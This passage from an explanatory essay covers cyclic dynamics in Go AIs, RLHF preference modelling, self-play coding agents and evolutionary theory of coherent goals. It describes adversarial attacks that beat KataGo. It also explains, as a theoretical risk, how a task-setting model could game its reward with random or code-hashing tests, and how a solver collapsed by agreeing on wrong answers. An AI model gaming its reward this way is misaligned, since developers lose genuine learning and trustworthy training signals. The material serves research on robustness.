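In general, we subtract what a player can guarantee against perfect play, but that is zero here because the players swap colours. Nobody can compute this maximum for Go because the game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any adversary gives a lower bound. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is at least $0.973 - 0.027 = 0.946$, out of a possible 1.

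### Perfect play has no cycles

Go itself has a best strategy despite the cycle. Most rule sets forbid repeating an earlier board position, so every game must end. In principle, one could label each finished game with its result and work backward, giving every earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. A perfect player gets at least the result that its colour can force, so nobody can beat it over two games with colours swapped. Every member of a cycle loses to some other member, so a perfect player can't belong to one.

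Rock–paper–scissors, by contrast, has no unbeatable move. Go's cycles, including the enormous ones that Czarnecki and colleagues proved exist, involve only imperfect players. The cycle among KataGo, the adversary and an amateur therefore comes from what these players have failed to learn.

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full board. Wu believes that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. On a 9-by-9 board, KataGo often estimates the chance of winning at around 70%, whereas a solved position would be a certain win, loss or tie. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most main lines have stayed stable since 2024, but evaluations of some other variations have changed a lot.

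Exploitability alone is a poor way to compare Go programs, because almost any imperfect program that always makes the same move in the same position has the maximum exploitability of 1. Suppose some line of play makes such a program lose with the colour that should win. Ignoring ties, an opponent that knew all its moves could win every game by playing perfectly with the winning colour and steering the game into that line of play with the other. Programs differ in how much computation it takes to find a winning strategy against them, and in whether that strategy exploits mistakes a person would easily avoid.

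### Three defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against such networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

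Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Each time, they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
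| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one back, but the rule against repeated positions forbids it. The network makes this mistake even though it receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

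For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers could also beat earlier defenders. So the contest didn't go in circles, but the final defender was still vulnerable to new attacks. A separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. More search helped the defender, reducing this attacker's win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits.

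The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly, which might help it recognize a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer entirely by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. At 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

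Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because developers have added many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. KataGo's first version to support transformers came out in July 2026, and its training run began switching to them in late August. The transformers are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the switch will remove the weakness, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer could.

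### Missing positions or a flawed network?

Self-play may simply produce too few of these positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo follows, starts every self-play game from an empty board. KataGo adds some variety by playing random opening moves or altering positions from past games, but those positions still come mostly from its own style of play. If both copies of a program wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the mistake rarely leads to a loss. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration.

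The passing attack supports this explanation. Just before KataGo lost, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but the actual result was a loss by about 86. The adversary's network, which was smaller but had trained on many such games, was typically off by only about 2 points. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions if it trains on enough of them.

The other explanation is that the network has a flaw that no training would remove. In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network may evaluate a group by following its stones in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as safe. He estimates that this shortcut works in over 99.9% of ordinary data, which leaves little pressure to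 learn a better method.

Extra examples have corrected most of the known errors, so the network is capable of better play. Wang and colleagues also compared a ring with an almost identical position in which one stone broke the loop. A few parts of the network responded very differently to the two, and training on ring positions changed those same parts. The transformer also lost, so convolution isn't the cause either.

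But missing positions can't be the whole explanation, because networks that had trained on many rings still lost to new kinds. Rings vary in size, number of liberties and the shape of the group inside, and there are too many combinations to cover one by one. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, but the networks seem to learn many separate cases, so they can still lose to a new combination.

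This failure to generalize could come from self-play or from the way neural networks learn in general. The transformer experiment doesn't show which, because the transformer also learned by self-play. A better test would be to train the same network against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's developers did, and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues consider population methods promising for Go, but finding new attacks would probably take a lot of computation. In their own nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

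## Language models trained against themselves or on cyclic preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. As long as an answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers the model gives, this is selection with constant fitness, and the average score should rise. But if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices. And if a model practises on tasks that another copy of it invents, its score depends on what that copy is doing.

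### One number per answer

Suppose three raters judge three answers. One ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot agree with the majority on every pair, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

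Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies Elo ratings. If answers $i$ and $j$ have numbers $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a rater prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so they should be 4 to 1 for A over C. That would mean 80% of raters prefer A to C, but only a third do.

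If the raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same number. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting numbers are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. Training would then favour A, although two of the three raters prefer C to A. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the answer that training favours depends on how often each pair is compared.

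Some newer reward models give each answer several numbers instead of one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes such a model, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes its mathematical form, which amounts to a sum of the disc games from the section on rock–paper–scissors. The model can represent cycles, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

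### A policy that no other is preferred to

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different goal in 2023, called Nash learning from human feedback. As Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a network estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. Two language models then play a game in which each tries to give the answer people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy (a rule for choosing answers, possibly at random) such that people prefer no other policy to it.

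If the payoff to an answer is the share of raters who prefer it minus the share who prefer its opponent, the example is rock–paper–scissors with stakes of one third. A policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every other policy.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* that such a policy always exists, and that if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the policy always gives that answer. They extend the approach to preferences that vary with the prompt or the user, and add a penalty that leaves each game with exactly one equilibrium.

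The only advantage of the even mix is that no alternative would be preferred to it. It doesn't make the raters happier on average. If the model always gave A, one rater would get their first choice, one their second and one their third. Under the mix, each rater gets each of these a third of the time. Exploitability, the margin by which the best alternative would be preferred, gives a fixed measure of progress even though no single answer has a fixed score. It is a third for "always A" and zero for the even mix. Simple self-play can still circle around the mix without approaching it.

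Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of answers if and only if there is no majority cycle. They also prove that, ties aside, Nash learning produces a mixture of answers exactly when no answer beats all the others, and that this mixture contains at least three answers. Fully optimized RLHF, by contrast, tends to settle on a single answer.

They then calculate how likely these situations are if each rater's ranking is partly random. As the number of possible answers grows, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. With three raters, the chance that one answer beats all the others roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples. This result assumes that no answer is far better than the rest, which is plausible when the request is for a poem but not when it is an arithmetic question. With thousands of answers, a cycle may also be harmless,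 because it may involve only mediocre ones.

### How often preferences cycle

Looking for cycles in small sets of answers that people or programs have actually compared is therefore more informative. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers ranked four AI-generated images per prompt on nine criteria, such as typography and colour. The study also drew random groups of five people from older data on sushi and film preferences. Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers instead of paying people to do it, and *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had such models compare four answers in pairs.

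| Who judged | What they compared | Sets with a cycle | Rate if judgments were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five designers, by majority | Four images | 6–15% | 21% |
| Five people, by majority | Four kinds of sushi | 11% | 21% |
| Five people, by majority | Four films | 15% | 21% |
| One language model | Four answers | 5–9% | 62.5% |

The last column differs because a person's random ranking is still a ranking, whereas a judge that flips a coin for each pair can contradict itself. (The 62.5% assumes no ties.)

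Cycles were less common than under random ranking on all nine criteria, and clearly so on four. They should have been more common if the designers had belonged to factions with opposed tastes, like the three raters in the example. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste, with individual variation. That fits the averages, though a few prompts could still have divided the designers into factions. The rates also don't carry over directly to larger groups, because one designer's change of mind can reverse a three-to-two majority and create or remove a cycle.

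When a single language model judges answers, cycles in its preferences can't come from disagreement between raters. The rate of cycles was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and *Voting with the Graph* treats them mainly as random error. Its method drops comparisons that contradict an approximate best overall ranking and trains on the rest. But some of the errors are systematic. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' verdicts depend partly on the order in which they see the two answers. For the stronger judges, showing each pair in both orders reduced non-transitive judgments by 17–44%, but some remained even among cases where the order made no difference.

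A much larger data set contains little sign of cycles, although it violates the Bradley–Terry formula. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. The formula failed most clearly for closely related models, probably because they differ in only a few details and those details decide the vote. Based on their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7%. Statistical models that allow cycles improved predictions by at most about 0.02% overall, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of models they hadn't seen. However, the votes compare models across many prompts, so cycles among the answers to a single prompt could average out.

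Finding no cycles is also weak evidence that there are none. The usual statistical tests assume that preferences are transitive and look for violations, so they can find none simply because there are too few data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that instead assumes preferences are not transitive and looks for evidence that they are.

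Cycles are easier to produce when one evaluation combines several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The search covered every set of three measures and needed only one cycle per subject, so the figure doesn't show how often cycles occur. But a developer who wants answers to be correct, short and cheap faces the same problem as the three raters.

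Many developers still use a single number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are partly intransitive, but uses Bradley–Terry as an approximation and tries to find inconsistent comparisons before they dominate training. Given the measured rates of intransitivity, this seems reasonable for most prompts. It is riskier on questions that divide people, because a single number can hide the disagreement.

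### One model sets tasks and another solves them

In StarCraft or Go, a stronger opponent automatically makes the game harder. Programming has no opponent, so developers who want self-play there use one copy of a model to set tasks for another. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained a single 32-billion-parameter network in both roles. As task-setter, it put a bug into a real software project and wrote or chose tests that detect it. As solver, it tried to repair the project so the tests passed.

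The solver's reward for each attempt was 1 if all the tests passed and −1 otherwise. The setter's reward depended on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts (typically eight) that succeeded. It was $1-1.8s$ if some attempts succeeded and some failed, −0.8 if all or none succeeded, and −1 if the bug failed automatic checks.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Setter's reward | Solver's average reward |
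|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.575 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the solver repairs a certain bug once in eight attempts, and after some training it succeeds seven times. The setter's reward for that bug falls from 0.775 to −0.575, although the bug is the same as before. To keep its reward up, the setter has to find bugs that are hard for the improved solver. If the solver repairs a bug with probability $p$, the setter's expected reward over eight attempts is

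$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

The last term accounts for the chance that every attempt fails. The total is highest, at about 0.37, when $p$ is about 0.26. The setter therefore does best when the solver fails about three times out of four, whatever the solver's ability.

Training raised the model's success rate on two sets of real software problems by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points. Throughout training, it did better than a model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. A solver trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse, so continuing to produce new bugs helped.

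But tying the setter's reward to a changing success rate seems to have contributed little. Wei and colleagues got almost equally good results when they rewarded the setter only for passing the automatic checks. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn much from. The bugs still changed during training because both roles used the same network, which kept learning.

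### When self-play survives

Other systems of this kind have collapsed, with the solver ending up worse than it started. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, investigated why, using a model with 4 billion parameters. The setter wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict what the program would print. They varied three things:

- The solver's reward was either for matching the program's real output or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
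- The setter's reward was higher the more often the solver failed, judged by either the real output or the output the setter had claimed.
- A filter, when switched on, admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran without errors and printed the same thing twice.

They repeated the experiment in a miniature language with 15 operations, in which each program that runs gives the same whole number every time. Before training, the model answered correctly about 14% of the time in Python and 53% in the miniature language.

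| Filter | Solver's reward | Setter's reward judged by | Python accuracy | Miniature-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Setter's claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Real output | Setter's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
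| Off | Agreement | Setter's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the solver learned in every run with the filter and collapsed in every run without it. The agreement reward lets the solver earn the maximum by giving the same wrong answer 16 times, and without the filter it came close to doing so within about 200 training steps. Collapse was faster when the setter's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because the setter then wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily.

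Rewarding the solver for the real output didn't prevent collapse in Python, because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run or depended on details such as how the computer displays decimals. In the miniature language, where this can't happen, solvers with that reward stayed near their starting level, and the gains with the filter were modest. Each figure comes from 150 test problems, so its standard error is about four percentage points.

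When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy in Python barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. When it let through 20%, accuracy was still 65.1%, but at 40% accuracy was only 0.4%. Even then, the score on a broader test that included other kinds of problems was slightly above its starting value.

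These experiments cover one small model and two closely related tasks, so they don't establish that a filter is always enough. Even with the strict filter, learning was fast for about 160 steps, continued more slowly until about step 440 while the solver reused old tasks, and then stopped. By then, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals were entering the pool, and loosening the filter did not help.

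### How a strong task-setter could stall learning

A setter that is too good at maximizing its reward could also stop the solver from learning. Wei and colleagues argue this on theoretical grounds but did not observe it in their experiments. The setter's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time, and the setter can reach that rate without teaching the solver anything. The simplest way is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The setter's average reward is then 0.37 and the solver's is −0.48, and nothing the solver learns about programming will change either number.

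Banning random tests would not be enough. A test could compute a number from the exact text of the solver's code and use that number to decide whether the code passes. The same code would always get the same result, but the result would have nothing to do with whether the code worked. If the setter couldn't change the tests, it could hide a similar fault in the project itself and scramble the project's code so thoroughly that the solver could never find the fault.

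A setter with fewer options could choose one narrow kind of task and adjust its difficulty. If the solver found long multiplication hard, the setter could keep adding digits as the solver improved. Every problem would be valid and have a correct answer, but the solver would practise only multiplication until it could get no better.

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, by contrast, Wei and colleagues expect more self-play to keep bringing the program closer to the best play. For task-setting, they recommend limiting self-play so that the setter does not find its best strategy. They also recommend basing tasks on a wide variety of real code and keeping the setter close to its original instructions. A setter that doesn't understand how its reward works may be unable to devise these tricks, however capable it is otherwise, and this may offer some protection.

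### What an external checker restores

A fixed checker, such as a program that runs code and compares the output with the correct one, scores a given answer the same way however the models change. If the tasks are fixed too, the solver's success rate is a single objective that training can increase. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse this case with a version of the replicator equation in which each possible answer is a type whose fitness is the slope of the objective with respect to that answer's probability. If the objective combines correctness with a suitable bonus for variety, it has only one peak, and in their idealized model training always reaches it. Without the bonus, training can still raise correctness, but the model may end up with only one of several good ways to solve a problem.

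The checker does not determine which tasks are set. When a setter chooses them, the solver's success rate is an average over a changing set of tasks, so it can stay at 26% whether the solver is improving quickly or learning nothing. A checker also does not guarantee that the tasks are worth learning, since long multiplication would pass any check. In Wei and colleagues' system, the setter does not control the computer that runs the tests, but it does supply the tests, which makes the random test possible.

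No checker can settle many of the questions that raters judge, such as which of two essays is better. A fixed panel's vote gives a stable verdict on each pair, but the verdicts may still form a cycle. Software is easier to check. Wei and colleagues could tell that their solver had improved because they tested it on real problems chosen without the setter.

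## Do agents shaped by changing opponents acquire coherent goals?

A process that maximizes nothing can still produce agents that pursue goals. In zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, the population cycles through strategies and its average payoff stays at zero. But someone who plays the game for money wants to win every round, whatever the opponent does.

An agent has a coherent goal if a stable ranking of outcomes accounts for its choices across situations. Whether it has one is a separate question from whether its reward rule stayed the same during training, and both are separate from whether the process that shaped it maximizes anything. A program that earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss has a fixed reward rule, even though its best move depends on its opponent. In Wei and colleagues' coding experiments, the setter's reward for a bug fell as the solver got better at repairing it, but the reward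 formula stayed the same. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had no fixed reward rule, because selection adjusted their internal rewards.

A fixed rule doesn't guarantee a coherent goal either. Rewarding wins may produce a program that looks for ways to win, or one that has stored many replies that happened to win. Against familiar opponents, the two might make the same moves.

Any behaviour fits some ranking of outcomes if the outcomes can include the behaviour itself. For example, a program that always plays rock fits a ranking that puts "having played rock" first. Attributing a goal to an agent therefore explains something only if the ranked outcomes are specified in advance, such as wins or food, and the ranking can be used to predict the agent's choices in new situations.

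### Grafen's four links

Grafen's Formal Darwinism aims to show that natural selection produces organisms that act as if they had a goal. It borrows the mathematics that economists use for rational choice, with a set of available traits and a quantity to maximize, here fitness. As Birch explains, Grafen connects this to genetics through two ideas. There is "scope for selection" if individuals differ in fitness, and "potential for positive selection" if some available trait would spread if anyone had it. Grafen then proves four links:

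- If everyone has the best available trait, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
- If everyone falls short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in fitness, the frequency of every gene changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, everyone has the best available trait.

Grafen thinks the links support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". The original proofs assume that everyone faces the same problem and that nobody's fitness depends on what others do. A 2006 version allows social interactions, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize, but still excludes frequency dependence. In 2011, the biologists Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested including it by counting the current mix of types as part of the environment.

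Rock–paper–scissors shows how little this guarantees. If a loss lowers fitness twice as much as a win raises it, everyone acts optimally when the three strategies are equally common, but even the slightest disturbance makes the population spiral away from that mix. The third link holds throughout the spiral, while paper, scissors and rock take turns spreading. Birch makes the general point that the links hold both for populations that steadily approach an optimum and for populations that never do, so they give no reason to expect one more than the other.

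Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, reports a similar objection from Samir Okasha, who argued in 2018 that Formal Darwinism can explain little adaptation because it leaves out frequency dependence and deals poorly with genetic constraints that lower a population's fitness. Bourrat tries to restore the connection at a larger scale. A type's fitness may depend on the mix of types in its own local population, but its average fitness across a great many local populations hardly depends on the mix in any one of them.

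This reply seems to work better for eyesight than for fighting. Good eyesight helps in almost any mix of neighbours. But if every local population of hawks and doves settles at half hawks, the average over all of them is still half hawks, with the same low payoff.

### Which goal would evolution produce?

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, start instead from the end state of evolution, an uninvadable strategy, meaning that every mutant that arises in a population using it eventually dies out. They look for a goal such that individuals who freely pursued it would, at a Nash equilibrium, choose exactly the uninvadable strategies.

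In a well-mixed population, the individual's own payoff is such a goal for every game considered. This is the strongest result supporting coherence under frequency dependence. The best action may change with the opponents, but the same ranking of outcomes explains each choice.

Identifying a goal that individuals evolve to act on is harder when offspring tend to stay near their parents, because neighbours are then often relatives. The textbook goal is to maximize one's own fitness plus everyone else's, weighted by relatedness. Lehmann and colleagues show that this goal can fail to match what evolves. In one example, neighbours reinforce each other's efforts and few offspring migrate. Individuals with the textbook goal would all settle on a level of effort that a mutant could invade. In another, neighbours' efforts weaken each other, and evolution can settle at a level that individuals with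 the textbook goal would abandon.

The problem is that a mutant's success depends on how many of its relatives live nearby, which depends on how well earlier carriers of the mutation did. A goal with fixed weights for relatives can't keep track of this. If selection is weak, though, the mutation hardly affects how relatives are distributed, and a suitable goal exists again. For two neighbours, it is

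$$u(x,y) = (1-\lambda)(1-r)\,\pi(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,r\,\pi(x,x) + \lambda(1-r)\left[\pi(x,y)-\pi(y,x)\right]$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against $y$, $r$ is relatedness, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly neighbours compete for places to breed. The first term is the individual's own payoff, the second is the payoff it would get if its neighbour played the same way, and the third is its own payoff minus its neighbour's.

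Suppose there are two adults in each place, one of them dies at a time, and half of all offspring migrate. Relatedness is then 1/3 and $\lambda$ is 1/7, so the three terms have weights in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. In the donation game, helping costs $c$ and gives the neighbour $b$. It therefore changes the goal in proportion to

$$6(-c) + 3(b-c) + (-c-b) = 2b - 10c$$

Individuals with this goal help only if $b$ is more than five times $c$. If only relatedness mattered, helping would be worthwhile when $b$ was more than three times $c$, but helping a neighbour also makes it a stronger competitor.

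The weak-selection result holds for games of any complexity and for traits that affect either survival or the number of offspring, but not migration. It describes populations that have already reached an uninvadable state, so it gives no reason to expect that populations will reach one. Lehmann and colleagues also point out that different goals can produce the same behaviour, so even behaviour that fit a goal perfectly would not show which goal, if any, the animal has.

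### When a taste for punishment pays

Economists also study what happens when evolution acts on preferences and individuals then choose whatever they prefer. The preferences that spread need not be preferences for fitness.

Suppose each animal sometimes owns food worth 4 and sometimes meets another animal that does. It can steal from an owner it meets. The owner then loses 2, but the thief gains only 1 because some of the food spoils. The owner can respond by punishing the thief, in which case the owner loses 1 more and the thief loses 3. An animal that cares only about its own payoff never punishes, since punishing doesn't recover the food. A "punisher" would rather lose 1 than let a thief go unpunished. Both kinds steal if they expect to gain.

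If everyone can see what owners prefer, nobody steals from a punisher, who keeps all 4. Thieves always steal from owners who care only about earnings, leaving them with 2. Punishers earn more whatever the mix of owners, so they take over without ever having to punish anyone.

Now suppose preferences are hidden and a share $p$ of owners are punishers. A thief expects to gain $1-3p$, so everyone steals as long as $p < 1/3$.

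| Owner | Payoff if preferences are visible | Payoff if preferences are hidden and punishers are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 4 | 1 |
| Cares only about payoff | 2 | 2 |

Rare punishers now die out. If they start above one third, nobody steals and both kinds keep 4, so selection doesn't favour either. But if an animal occasionally steals by mistake, punishing it lowers the punishers' payoff, and they slowly decline. Once they drop below a third, everyone steals and the decline speeds up. Eventually only payoff-maximizers remain, and an owner and a thief together get 3 instead of 4.

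Between these extremes, suppose that thieves recognize an owner's preferences with probability $v$. A rare punisher then averages $1+3v$ as an owner, which is more than 2 if $v$ is above one third. The signal also has to be hard to fake, because an animal that looked like a punisher but never punished would keep its food without the losses that come from punishing.

Punishers have a coherent goal, but it differs from what selection rewards. So even where selection reliably produces agents with stable preferences, these may depend on what others can see. This kind of deterrence requires a game in which both sides can lose at once. It would be useless in a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, where whatever hurts the opponent helps the player.

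The unused threat also illustrates a remark by Lehmann and colleagues that Nash equilibria require good choices only in situations that occur. As long as nobody steals, selection has no effect on how owners would respond to theft.

### Dominated strategies that survive

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more no matter what everyone else does. No agent that cared about its payoff and understood the game would use such a strategy. If selection or learning reliably produced coherent goals, dominated strategies should at least disappear.

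Agents shaped by changing opponents need not acquire coherent goals, as Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) show in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*. Hofbauer and Sandholm take rock–paper–scissors, with a gain of 1 for a win and a loss of 2 for a defeat, and add a "feeble twin" of scissors that wins and loses against the same moves but always earns $d$ less. Agents occasionally review their strategy and may switch to any that currently earns more.

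Suppose that $d$ is 0.3 and the population is 20% rock, 60% paper, 10% scissors and 10% twin. Scissors earn 0.2, the twin −0.1, paper −0.2 and rock −1. The twin earns less than scissors but more than rock and paper, which 80% of agents play. If agents switch at a rate equal to the difference in payoff, others adopt the twin at a rate of 0.24, while twin players leave it for scissors at a rate of only 0.03. The twin declines later, when rock becomes common, but the population keeps cycling, so the conditions that favor the twin return.

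Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated how large the handicap $d$ can be before the twin stops regularly reaching a given share of the population.

| Agents switch to strategies that earn more than | Twin reaches 10% | Twin reaches 5% | Twin reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population average | $d$ up to 0.14 | $d$ up to 0.19 | $d$ up to 0.22 |
| Their own strategy | $d$ up to 0.31 | $d$ up to 0.47 | $d$ up to 0.66 |

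A handicap of 0.66 is large in a game where a win is worth 1.

Their main theorem shows that for every rule meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The rule must respond smoothly to payoffs, growth rates must be positively correlated with payoffs whenever the population is changing, the population must come to rest only at Nash equilibria, and agents must discover an unused strategy if it is the best one.

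The replicator equation doesn't meet these conditions, because a type that is absent stays absent. It eliminates the twin because scissors always grow faster by $d$. With a handicap of 0.3, the ratio of twins to scissors halves about every 2.3 units of time, however the population cycles. But a feeble twin survived when Hofbauer and Sandholm gave 10% weight to the rule of switching to any better strategy and the rest to the replicator equation. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found that even pure imitation can preserve dominated strategies, if the way agents imitate favours rare or common strategies.

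All of this depends on the population not settling, because if payoffs stopped changing, even simple rules would lead agents to the best strategy. It also depends on agents not comparing scissors directly with the twin. That comparison is easy with four strategies but may be impossible in a complicated game. A learner whose opponents keep changing can therefore keep an inferior habit, as long as the habit regularly does better than whatever else the learner might have done.

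### Circular choices that serve a single goal

Animals that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A can be following a strategy that maximizes fitness, even though they seem to have no coherent goal. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed this in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. In their model, the options on offer affect what the animal can expect later, and even an option it doesn't choose may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

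McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found the same for an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014). The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the two assumptions behind the result: the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

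A simplified example shows how this can happen. A bird finds two of three foods at a time, and its fitness depends only on the total energy it gets from them. It has to start eating a food before that food is gone.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Between A and B, the bird should take A first, because B will still be there two minutes later, while A won't last the minute it takes to eat B. Between B and C, it should take B first for the same reason. Between C and A, whichever it leaves will be gone, so it should take C, which has more energy. The bird chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and each time it gets as much energy as possible.

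So the bird has a coherent goal. Its choices look circular only to an observer who treats "taking A" as the outcome, rather than the whole meal. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* interprets the 2014 result this way, since the presence or absence of an option carries information that a good strategy should use. These models are therefore weak evidence against coherent goals, and better evidence that a few pairwise choices are a poor test for them.

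The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can have circular preferences among three odours. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Differences between individual worms did not explain the cycle, which the paper attributes to effects within single sensory neurons. The cycle looks more like a quirk of the worm's sense of smell than a strategy.

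Yet *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that the same species chooses between foods as if it were maximizing utility. Its test was stricter than pairwise choice because it also varied the amounts on offer. The paper lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. In one experiment, male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two at a time, and their preferences formed a perfect ranking. If each of the 45 preferences had been a coin flip, the chance of a perfect ranking would have been about one in ten million.

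Some apparent cycles may be artefacts of the experiments. Researchers can't tell animals what the options are, as they can with people, so the animals have to learn by experience. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that repeated exposure to different sets of options can change an animal's state, so the animal may be in a different state when it makes each choice. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, add that selection favours rules that perform well where they evolved. Several rules might do equally well there, and some of them might do very badly in a laboratory.

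### Programs trained against many opponents

Varied opponents could plausibly push a learner towards a single flexible goal. A program that meets one opponent with one weakness can learn a fixed sequence of moves. If it meets a thousand opponents that each require a different reply, it needs a long list of replies, which is useless against the next opponent. A program that predicts what its moves will lead to, and picks those that lead to a win, can handle all of these opponents. Training should favour prediction if the network can learn it.

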